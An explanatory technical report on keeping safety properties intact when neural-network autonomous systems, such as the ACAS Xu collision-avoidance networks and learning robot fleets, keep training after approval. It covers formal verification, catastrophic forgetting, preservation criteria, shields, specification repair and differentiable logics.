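# Assuring autonomous systems that keep learning: logical constraints on continual learning

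## Why approval of a fixed model does not carry over to one that keeps learning

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that choose their own actions with little or no human direction, such as warehouse robots, self-driving cars, inspection drones, and software that chooses which way an aircraft should turn. Many of them contain neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Before such a system enters service, its developer gathers evidence that it is safe enough, and a customer or regulator decides whether to accept that evidence. The evidence applies to the network as it was when tested. If training continues afterwards, the network changes, and how much of the earlier evidence still applies is an open question.

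Assurance, the gathering and judging of such evidence, is unsettled even for systems that stay fixed. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call it unresolved for autonomous systems generally in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop. Learning after approval makes assurance harder, but according to Flinkow, in *Formal Verification of Continuous-Learning Cyber-Physical Systems*, most verification approaches assume that a model stops learning once it is deployed.

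### What a network's weights determine

A small and well-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft on horizontal turns when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. Researchers then showed that 45 small neural networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes in total, could replace the table. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, explains how the networks are used. The system chooses which network to consult based on the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network then scores each of the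 five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The same encounter always produces the same scores as long as the weights are fixed. Changing the weights changes the aircraft's collision-avoidance logic, even though the code and hardware stay the same.

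Training moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. The trouble is that no weight belongs to one input. Take a toy network with two neurons,

$$f(x) = w_1 \max(0, x) + w_2 \max(0, x-1), \qquad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 0,$$

and suppose it must never output more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. It meets that requirement. Now a single new example arrives: at x = 3 the output should be 4, where the network gives 3. One training step on half the squared error, with step size 0.05, moves the weights to 1.15 and 0.10. The output at 3 improves to 3.65. But the output at 1 has risen to 1.15, and the network now breaks the requirement for every input between about 0.87 and 1, a range in which there was no new data at all.

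The same thing happens in larger networks. To a first approximation, a training step changes the output at an input x by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}},$$

where η is the step size, θ stands for all the weights and L is the loss, meaning the error on the new data. The change vanishes only if the two gradients happen to be perpendicular, and nothing in ordinary training makes them so.

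### Testing and proof

Developers can check a network by running it on many inputs. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* describes this as insufficient to show that no faulty behaviour exists. The inputs vary continuously, so a bad region can lie between the samples. If all 1.5 million encounters had gone well, the test would support 95% confidence that fewer than about two in a million go wrong, and only for encounters drawn the way the simulator draws them.

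Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification (a precise statement of required behaviour) for every input covered, including untested ones. One specification for ACAS Xu is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks such a rule. It treats the weighted sums as linear equations and splits the search into separate cases for a neuron being on or off only when necessary. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the rule holds for every input in those ranges.

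A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any property is true or false. *DeepSafe* (2017), a robustness study that used Reluplex as its engine, describes the procedure as both. This is correct in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and *Reluplex* acknowledges that the safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

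One of the properties checked in 2017 applied only to the network used when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should either repeat that advisory or indicate that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the planned fix was to retrain the network.

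Retraining might well fix that fault, but it would also change the weights on which every other proof about the network depended. The old properties may still hold for the retrained network, but they have to be checked again. Researchers have since measured how often they fail.

### Forgetting, and the usual remedies

Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of data or tasks, usually without full access to the earlier data. Its best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses behaviour it learned earlier when it trains on new data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on a new task B changes the weights that mattered for an earlier task A. Forgetting does not occur when the data for both tasks are available together, because training can then fit the weights to both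 at once.

Their experiments also show the trade-off between retaining and learning. They trained one network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed order. With ordinary training, performance on the first task collapsed as soon as the second began. When they tied every weight equally to its old value, the first task survived much better, but the network could no longer learn the second one properly. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, ties each weight in proportion to its importance. While learning task B, it minimises

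$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right],$$

where the first term is the error on task B, a₁, a₂ and so on are the values the weights had after task A, each F estimates how sharply the error on task A rises when its weight moves, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new. With this penalty the network learned the later tasks and kept the earlier ones, with a modest growth in errors.

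Later tests of elastic weight consolidation have had mixed results. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs learning of new tasks. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cite experiments on robot tasks in which the method retained less of old tasks and learned less of new ones than unprotected fine-tuning.

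Two other common remedies are replay and freezing parts of the network. Replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. How well it works depends on how well those examples represent the old tasks, and the store has to grow with the number of tasks. Freezing leaves only small added modules to train. It comes closest to a guarantee, because a module whose weights have not changed still computes what it did before. But the system must still pick the right module at the right moment, and Gao and colleagues point out that frozen parts cannot improve.

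None of these methods proves anything about safety. Penalties and replay protect average performance on examples like the old ones, but a safety property must hold for every input in a region, including inputs that the old data barely covered. A penalty also discourages changes to the model without ruling them out, so training can still make a change if the gain on the new task outweighs the penalty.

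### Robots that learn in service

Fleets of robots now learn from their own work. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. All the robots shared one policy, the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A central learner trained on their runs and on corrections from human operators, who could take over, and it sent the fleet a new version of the policy every 50 training steps. After four hours the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. In the published algorithm, the learner does not test a new version before sending it to the robots.

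*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of 96 robots, in which people label each run a success or a failure and reset the scene. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or two failures in 120 trials. That is an impressive gain in reliability, but it doesn't establish safety, because a success rate doesn't show what the arm did in the two failed runs or whether it came near anyone's hand in the 118 successful ones.

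Studies disagree about how badly such robots forget. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a policy trains on one set of real demonstrations after another without protection against it, though its improved recipe held up over ten varied tasks. It also cites an earlier study that found plain sequential training sufficient when combined with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and argues that tests on closely related tasks understate the problem. In simulation, *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained a policy in four phases on increasingly long household tasks, and performance on the earlier tasks fell once training on them stopped. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, still lists forgetting and the tension between stability and new learning among the limits of lifelong learning.

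Who is right matters less for assurance than one might think, because a policy can keep its success rate on every old task and still lose a safety property at some input that no trial covered.

### Three kinds of change

Some systems adapt without changing their weights. Gao and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that infers the terrain and its own load from its recent motion and feeds that estimate into a fixed walking network. The robot's behaviour changes, but the network still computes the same function, so a proof that covered every possible value of the estimate would still hold. An update changes the learned part of the system. Updates can happen in three ways, which regulators treat differently.

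Engineers can retrain the model and release a new version, as in ordinary software maintenance. The survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends a fixed loop: find what the system does badly, collect data on it, update the model offline, test it on new and old tasks and against the safety constraints, and deploy it only if it passes. The previous version stays available in case the new one has to be withdrawn. Gao and colleagues add that releasing a version and activating it on a particular robot are separate decisions, because the new weights may not suit that robot's sensors, controllers or monitors. A person can refuse the update at either point.

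A system can update its own weights on the device under rules the developer has set in advance. These rules specify which weights may change, by how much, and what check must come first. As a hypothetical example, an ACAS Xu network might be allowed to adjust the five constants in its output layer within a narrow range. The evidence gathered before approval could then cover every network the rules permit, provided the rules are tight enough to analyse.

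If a system learns without restriction while in operation, any weight may change in response to whatever it encounters, and the new behaviour takes effect before anyone has examined it. Approval would have to cover every network that training might produce, which in practice would rule out almost nothing.

Real systems do not fit these categories neatly. During learning in service, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that interprets images and language and trained only the part that generates movements. Preset rules determined which weights could change and when new ones were deployed, but no rule limited what the resulting policy might do.

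### Why not simply stop learning, or check everything again

Forbidding updates is the simplest answer and may be right for some systems, but a fixed network has its own risks. Cameras age, joints wear, and the objects and people around a robot change, so the conditions of use drift away from those of the tests. *Physical AI* argues more broadly that the world is much larger than anything a robot can represent, so training before deployment will always miss some situations. Sometimes the evidence itself reveals a fault, as it did with ACAS Xu, and leaving the weights unchanged then means flying with a known error.

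Fully revalidating the system after every update would solve this problem in principle, but it takes a lot of computing. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total to check the ten main ACAS Xu properties, excluding runs that hit the time limit, and one property of one network took 50 hours. Reluplex was a proof of concept, and current verifiers are far faster on networks of this size, but robot policies are harder to verify. The one that Wang and colleagues trained includes a language model with about two billion weights and takes camera images as input, for which even writing the specification is hard.

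Physical trials scale no better. The longer tasks in that study take three to five minutes each, so running 120 trials of one task, the number used in the 96-robot study, would occupy one robot for six to ten hours. The entire learning run took four hours. Using more robots would shorten the wait, as would releasing new versions less often, which the gated loop in *Physical AI* in effect does. But with less frequent releases, a robot with a known fault has to keep working with it, or stand idle, until the checks are finished.

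## What it means for a safety property to survive an update

Any check that takes less work than full revalidation has to test for particular properties, so the developer must first decide which properties an update has to preserve. Researchers use different criteria, and an update can meet one and fail another. Logical preservation requires a rule to hold for every input in some region. Statistical preservation limits the average error on the old data. Retained accuracy means that no listed ability gets worse. Temporal preservation concerns the order of events in whole runs of the system.

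### A rule for every input in a region

Logical preservation starts from a precondition, the set of inputs a rule covers, and a postcondition, what must hold of the output for every one of them. A network with weights θ satisfies the rule if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{post}(f_\theta(x)),$$

and an update from θ to θ′ preserves the rule if the statement is true of both. The outputs themselves may change. A collision-avoidance network that used to advise a strong left turn in some encounter may advise a weak right turn afterwards, as long as the rule permits both. Without that freedom there would be no room to learn.

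The rule that ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on is property 3 in *Reluplex*. Its precondition is a box in the five inputs:

| Input | Range | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Relative heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite |
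| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | |

The postcondition requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so it must advise a turn. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The system uses the other three when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost. They are presumably excluded because doing nothing is then reasonable. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing.

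The box for Property 3 excludes some nearly head-on approaches. Headings run from −π to π, so intruders with relative headings of 3.12 and −3.12 are on courses only about 2.5 degrees apart, but the property covers only the first.

Later work sometimes reverses the scoring. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) trained their own ACAS Xu networks and took the highest output as the advice, so in their version "clear of conflict" must not have the highest output. For one of these networks, the verifier bounded the outputs over the whole precondition. "Clear of conflict" stays between −3.35 and 1.75 and "weak right" between 2.04 and 2.39, so "weak right" always scores higher, which proves the property. "Weak left" stays between −5.66 and −4.75, always the lowest of the five. The network therefore never advises "weak left" in these encounters, but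 it would always do so under the 2017 convention, which takes the lowest output as the advice. A property copied between studies with opposite conventions becomes a different rule unless the comparison is reversed.

Pham and Sun also measured how often ordinary retraining breaks such rules. They took 42 networks that satisfied property 3 and trained them further on examples from a different region. Five lost the property. They had also verified 50 robustness properties across two image classifiers. Each property required that tiny changes to a particular picture leave its label unchanged, and none survived training on new classes. All ten fairness properties of an income predictor survived. Pham and Sun suspect that the outcome depends mostly on how far the new data differ from the old. Their verifier is sound but incomplete, so some of the "lost" properties may still hold, but this helps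 assurance little because the verifier can no longer prove them.

### An average over the old data

Five numbers make a precondition easy to write. Nobody can write one for "a camera image with a pedestrian in it", so developers of such systems usually fall back on data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define safety for an update mechanism M, meaning any procedure that takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is δ-safe if

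$$\text{for every } D':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{old task}}\big[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

Here φ scores mistakes. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ is the highest error rate the developer will accept on the old task. The condition must hold for every possible new dataset, including one an attacker has built, so a few good recent updates don't show that a mechanism meets it.

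An average can still hide a concentrated failure. If ACAS Xu encounters were drawn evenly from the whole input range, about one in 40 million would fall inside the input region that property 3 covers. A network could advise "clear of conflict" in every head-on encounter in that region, and its average error would barely change. Real encounters are not spread evenly, but the rare and dangerous ones still count for little in an average. Scoring them separately solves this problem, but someone has to have thought of them first.

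There is also the matter of estimating the average from a finite test set. For error rates, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, under which N independent test examples support the claim with confidence 1 − β if the measured error is at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

If the error limit is 5% and the required confidence is 99%, the measured error must be at most 3.5% with 10,000 examples and at most 0.2% with 1,000. With 900 examples, even a perfect score is not enough. The examples must also be fresh, because a developer who uses them to choose the model can no longer rely on the inequality.

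### No loss on any listed ability

A low overall error also leaves room for trades, in which a model gets better at recognising clear skies and worse at recognising snow. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, rule this out by looking at each protected ability separately. An update has what they call model developmental safety if

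$$L_k(\text{new model}) \le L_k(\text{old model}) \quad \text{for each protected ability } k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where each L is the expected loss on that ability. The yardstick is the old model's own performance, however good or bad that was, where δ-safety uses a fixed limit. The word "safety" may mislead here. Li and colleagues separate their notion from AI safety in general, and the definition protects whatever abilities the developer lists, whether or not anyone could be hurt by losing them.

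Their method trains on the new ability while treating the inequalities as constraints. Let h stand for the amount by which the loss on ability k exceeds the old model's loss, measured on stored examples. Training then minimises

$$F_{\text{new}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max(h_k, 0)^2,$$

where F is the loss on the new ability and β is now the strength of the penalty. An ability that has not got worse contributes nothing. One that has got worse pulls the weights back in proportion to how far it has slipped. Elastic weight consolidation ties down the weights whatever happens to the outputs, whereas this penalty leaves the weights free until a protected loss rises. Li and colleagues also gave each class its own small adjustable part in the text half of the model, which in their tests made the constraints easier to satisfy.

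They tested the method on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP recognises the weather in a driving scene by scoring the image against captions such as "the weather is foggy". Starting from a version already tuned on the BDD100K driving images, they tried to improve one class at a time: foggy weather, overcast weather, or tunnel scenes. The dataset had only 57 foggy training images, so they added captioned images from the internet. They ran each setting five times and counted a run as successful if accuracy did not fall on any protected class. The table gives successful runs, then average accuracy on the class being improved.

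| Stored examples per protected class | Foggy | Overcast | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 39.5% | 73.6% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 0 of 5; 57.2% | 0 of 5; 87.9% | 2 of 5; 93.6% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5; 49.3% | 1 of 5; 78.3% | 3 of 5; 87.2% |
| 2,000 | 5 of 5; 43.3% | 3 of 5; 75.6% | 5 of 5; 91.1% |
| 4,000 | 5 of 5; 42.8% | 5 of 5; 75.3% | 5 of 5; 87.2% |

Nearly all the rival methods improved the new class but lost accuracy on some protected class in every run. A penalty with one constant weight for all protected classes did no better. In a test with 364 protected scene types, performance still fell on about 30 of them with a weight of 10,000.

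The method can keep all the protected classes in every run, but the model then gains less from the update. The gain on foggy weather shrank from almost 18 points to about 3, and the gain on overcast weather shrank to less than 2, which is within the variation between runs. Tunnels were much easier, perhaps because the model had so much to gain there.

"Guaranteed" also overstates these results. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. In theory, a model that meets the constraints on the stored examples will nearly meet them on new ones, but the allowed gap is wide. With five protected classes, 4,000 examples per class and 95% confidence, one of the two error terms alone allows a loss of about five percentage points.

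Small losses can also add up. When Li and colleagues improved a model's accuracy in overcast weather and then in fog, its accuracy on snowy scenes fell slightly in the second round. They call this minor, but strictly it breaks their own definition. If each new model becomes the standard for the next, ten unnoticed losses of half a point total five points. Comparing every version with the one originally approved would prevent that drift.

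### Rules about whole runs

Many safety rules concern what happens over time. Suppose a warehouse robot must not enter a loading zone until a person has cleared it. A single camera image and motor command cannot show whether the robot obeys this rule, because that depends on what happened earlier.

Linear temporal logic is a language for such rules. It describes a run as a sequence of steps, at each of which statements like "the robot is in the zone" are true or false, and it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The loading-zone rule becomes

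$$\neg\,\text{zone}\;\; W\;\; \text{cleared},$$

where ¬ means "not" and W is the weak until. The formula is true of a run if the robot is outside the zone at every step before the first clearance. If clearance never comes, the robot must stay outside for good. The ordinary until, written U, also requires that clearance does come at some point. A robot that waited outside forever would then violate the rule, although waiting is what its designers wanted and the clearance is not in its power.

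Writing the rule as a formula also shows that the English didn't specify whether clearance must last. The formula imposes no constraint after the first clearance, so the robot may enter an hour later, even if the person has withdrawn permission and a truck is reversing. If the designers want clearance to be in force the whole time, they need a different formula: always, if the robot is in the zone, then the zone is cleared.

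An update preserves a temporal property if every possible run of the updated system in its environment still satisfies the formula. This is harder to establish than a rule about single outputs, because each output affects the next input. A slightly different turn puts the robot in a slightly different position, and after a few seconds it may be somewhere the old network never took it.

Experiments on small grid worlds show that the share of safe decisions can differ widely from the share of safe runs. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained networks to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, retrained them on a lake with the holes moved, and then tested them on the first lake again. After ordinary retraining, the networks still chose a safe move in 88% of the positions where a wrong move could be fatal, but only 10% of their runs were safe. With elastic weight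 consolidation, they chose a safe move in 94% of those positions, and 60% of their runs were safe. In a second game, where the networks had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, 93% of critical decisions and all runs were safe after ordinary retraining.

The difference is presumably due to where the bad decisions occurred. In the lake game they were on the usual route, while in the apple game they were in positions the network never reached from its starting point. A rule that covers every critical position is therefore stricter than a test of typical runs. It also still applies if somebody later starts the robot from a different place.

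### Guarantees before, after and during operation

Each kind of preservation can also be established at different times. Anisimov and colleagues distinguish guarantees established before an update, checks on the result afterwards, and intervention while the system runs.

δ-safety requires a guarantee that covers datasets that do not exist yet, so testing one finished model cannot establish it. The usual approach is to prove that all weights in a region are safe and keep every update inside that region. Later updates then need no further proof about the old task. But the region also limits what the system can learn, and the developer has to accept that limit before knowing what future tasks will require.

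A check after training does not restrict the training itself. The developer uses a verifier or a test set to decide whether to accept the result. Pham and Sun do this with proofs. Li and colleagues build their constraints into training, but they still have to test each model to find out whether it kept its abilities, and with few stored examples it often had not. If a check fails, the developer has an old model that needed improving and a new one that is not fit for use.

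A shield instead intervenes during operation. It is a component outside the network that replaces any action that would break the rule, so the complete system can stay safe even if the network has forgotten everything. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may mask forgetting, whereas their own method would prevent it. The objection has some merit, because if the shield steps in once a month before an update and every minute after it, the system has come to depend on a single component even though no rule has been broken. Logging the interventions would at least let a developer notice this.

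### Preserved, and still useless or unsafe

A system that never updates satisfies all four definitions if the original system did. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that, under their definition, a mechanism that always returns a change of zero is perfectly δ-safe. For temporal properties, the surroundings must also stay the same, because a fixed network can start to break a rule about runs when the world around it changes. Property 3 is even easier to satisfy, since a network that advised "strong left" in every encounter would satisfy it forever. A developer therefore also has to state how well the system must do its job.

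None of them requires the new task to be safe either. Anisimov and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only the first lake. Their theorem would still hold if the network avoided every hole in the first lake but steered the agent into one in the new lake. Safety on the new task therefore needs a separate specification and separate evidence. The protected network did learn to cross the new lake in their main experiment, but they note that in general the permitted region may contain no network that reaches the goal.

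An old rule and a new one can require opposite outputs and still be compatible if they apply to different inputs. Pham and Sun took their retraining examples from the region of property 10, which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict", because property 3 forbids that advice. Property 10 concerns intruders at least 36,000 feet away and property 3 those within 1,800 feet, so one network can satisfy both, and Reluplex had proved both for one of the original networks.

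Two rules contradict each other only when they cover the same input and no output satisfies both. On the frozen lakes, a move that is safe from a given square on one map can be fatal from the same square on the other. The experimenters avoided this conflict by giving the network an extra input that identifies the lake, so that the same square on each map counts as a different input. A robot in a warehouse seldom gets such a label. Without one, training cannot preserve both rules when they conflict, and a person has to decide which takes priority.

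### Safe in isolation, unsafe in the air

Property 3 is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns one output of one network. Keeping aircraft apart, which is the purpose of ACAS Xu, is a closed-loop property because it depends on how the aircraft responds, what the system advises a second later, and what the intruder does.

A network can satisfy property 3 without preventing a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other at the same height. In the encounters property 3 covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest advisory turns an aircraft by 3 degrees per second, which moves it about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, a near collision will follow even if the network obeys the property. The advice that could have prevented it was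 due much earlier, in encounters that property 3 does not cover.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the complete loop safe. To make this as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from the near collisions, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier situations could lead there. If a chain reached back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they replayed that encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

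Near collisions turned up in under a minute. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, they found an average of 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

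The version with rounded inputs has been proven safe for part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, the original system again has a near collision. Flinkow (2026) uses this example in *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* to distinguish the specification of a component from that of the system around it.

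These networks did not avoid every collision over the full range of speeds, even with their proven properties, so an update that preserves those properties does not guarantee collision avoidance. Even where the loop is safe today, an update can cause new collisions by changing the network's advice for intruders five miles away, while leaving its advice inside the box of property 3 unchanged. Bak and Tran's method only requires running the network, whatever its size or design, so a developer could repeat the proof after each update. But the method depends on the network having few inputs, so it would not work on camera images.

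### When the specification is wrong

Sometimes the specification itself is wrong, a possibility this section has so far ignored. Property 2 of ACAS Xu stated that for a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. An update to remove these violations would have changed the networks' weights unnecessarily and risked invalidating the proofs of their other properties.

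Rules may also depend on assumptions about the environment that turn out to be false. The clearest work on this concerns controllers that a program constructs directly from a specification, without a neural network. These specifications are often written in GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic that makes the construction fast enough to be practical. They combine assumptions about what the environment will do with guarantees about what the controller will do. If the environment breaks an assumption, the specification no longer requires the controller to meet its guarantees.

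*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. The controller guarantees that each device that asks for access eventually gets it, that the two never have access at the same time, and that neither has access while the connection is locked. The designers assumed that the connection is never locked. Once somebody locks it in operation, all the guarantees lapse, including the one against simultaneous access, which has nothing to do with locks.

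Georgescu and colleagues look for a revised specification that meets four conditions. The new assumptions must allow the environment's observed behavior, and they must be weaker than the old ones. The guarantees must be the same or weaker, and a controller that satisfies the revised specification must exist. An earlier repair method met these conditions by deleting the assumption and, with it, the guarantee about locked connections. A better repair keeps every guarantee by assuming only that a locked connection will eventually be unlocked. Replacing all assumptions and guarantees with "true" also meets the four conditions, but it is the worst repair because the controller may then do anything.

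In their five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found revisions that kept all the original guarantees, but the conditions do not require this. A system that may revise its own specification while running can always "preserve" safety by weakening its guarantees. An earlier thesis on the same problem, Benjamin (2020), *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime*, sets useful limits on revision. Its method revises only the assumptions, waits for repeated violations so that one odd event does not trigger a change, and lets the user mark assumptions that the program must not change. A person would need to protect safety guarantees in the same way before the system enters service.

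## Logical constraints in the training loss

Li and colleagues protected old abilities by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever performance on one of them slipped. A penalty can also come from a logical rule. Training cannot use the rule directly because a rule is either true or false, and a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't affect whether it is true, so it gives no useful gradient. A differentiable logic translates a formula into a number that measures how far the formula is from being true. Training can then reduce that number along with the ordinary error.

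### From a formula to a penalty

Fischer and colleagues designed the DL2 translation, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, for neural networks in 2019. A DL2 value of 0 means true, and any value above 0 serves as the penalty. Fuzzy logics, which are older and had other purposes, use degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so the penalty is 1 minus the degree of truth. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) gives these rules for DL2 and for the Gödel logic, one of several fuzzy logics. Here a and b are numbers, such as two network outputs, while A and B are the values of smaller formulas.

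| Formula | DL2 penalty | Gödel degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 1 − max(a − b, 0) / (abs(a) + abs(b)) |
| A and B | A + B | min(A, B) |
| A or B | A × B | max(A, B) |
| if A then B | the penalty for "not A, or B" | 1 if A < B, otherwise B |

Because DL2 has no rule for "not", it pushes the negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". A strict comparison adds a small penalty for ties, which the example below leaves out.

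Property 2 of ACAS Xu, under which "clear of conflict" must never have the highest (worst) score, makes a good example. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write this as a chain of alternatives: the score for "clear of conflict" is below the score for weak left, or below the one for weak right, and so on. With three outputs instead of five, the rule is

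$$(y_0 < y_1) \;\lor\; (y_0 < y_2).$$

Suppose the outputs are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. Output 0 is the largest, so the rule is broken. The first comparison fails by 0.2 and the second by 0.6. DL2 multiplies the two penalties and gets 0.12. The Gödel logic takes the greater degree of truth, which amounts to taking the smaller penalty, 0.2. (With the fuzzy comparison in the table, the two penalties would be 0.11 and 0.43, but the logic would still pick the first.) The gradients show what training does next:

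| Rule for "or" | Gradient for output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (DL2) | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Minimum | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Training moves each output against its gradient. Both rules lower output 0 and raise output 1, and DL2 also raises output 2 a little. The minimum rule ignores output 2, which does little harm here because one true comparison is enough. DL2's product, however, gives very small gradients in some cases where a tiny correction would be enough. If the outputs were 1.0, 0.99 and 0.99, the gradient for output 0 would be only 0.02 under DL2, compared with 1 under the minimum rule.

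Ignoring one part matters more with "and". If two requirements have degrees of truth 0.1 and 0.2, raising the second to 0.9 leaves the Gödel value at 0.1, so the improvement doesn't lower the loss. DL2 adds the penalties, so every part counts, but stating a requirement twice doubles its weight, whereas repetition makes no difference in ordinary logic. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no smooth rule for "and" can at once reward progress on every part, ignore repetition and give the same result however the parts are grouped.

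Rules of the form "if A then B" cause the most trouble in practice, because they are true whenever A is false. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers on rules such as "if the network gives 'cat' a probability of at least 10%, then 'dog' must be at least as probable as 'frog'". With the Reichenbach fuzzy logic, accuracy fell from 63% to 13%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The network had learned to keep "cat" improbable even for pictures of cats. Training with DL2 avoided this problem and raised accuracy by a few points. A network can't satisfy the ACAS Xu properties this way, because their preconditions concern the position and speed of the aircraft, which the network cannot change.

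### Finding the worst point

The rule has to hold throughout its precondition, so the penalty should come from the point where the network does worst. Training then minimises

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) \max_{x \,\in\, \text{pre}} \text{penalty}\big(\text{post}(f_\theta(x))\big),$$

where λ now sets the balance between the task and the rule.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst violation of a constraint. In one of Flinkow and colleagues' tests, the constraint was that small changes to the pixels of a handwritten digit should not shift any output probability by more than 0.1. After ordinary training, it held for 79% of images when the changes were random, but for 0.02% when a program searched for a harmful change.

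The usual search method, projected gradient descent, keeps the weights fixed and moves the input in the direction that increases the penalty. If the input leaves the permitted region, the program moves it back to the edge and continues. Because a search can get stuck, Flinkow and colleagues repeated it from between 3 and 70 random starting points, with 20 to 40 steps each time.

The toy network from the start of the report shows how a gradient search for violations can get stuck. After its update, the network computes 1.15 max(0, x) + 0.10 max(0, x − 1), and it must not output more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. A search that starts at 0.95, where the penalty is about 0.09, moves right and ends at 1, the worst point, where the penalty is 0.15. But a search that starts at 0.3 doesn't move, because the rule holds there and the DL2 penalty is zero at all nearby inputs, which leaves no slope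 to follow. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, suggest replacing max(a − b, 0) with the smooth function log(1 + e^(a−b)), whose slope is never zero. At 0.3 its slope is about 0.39, so the search moves right.

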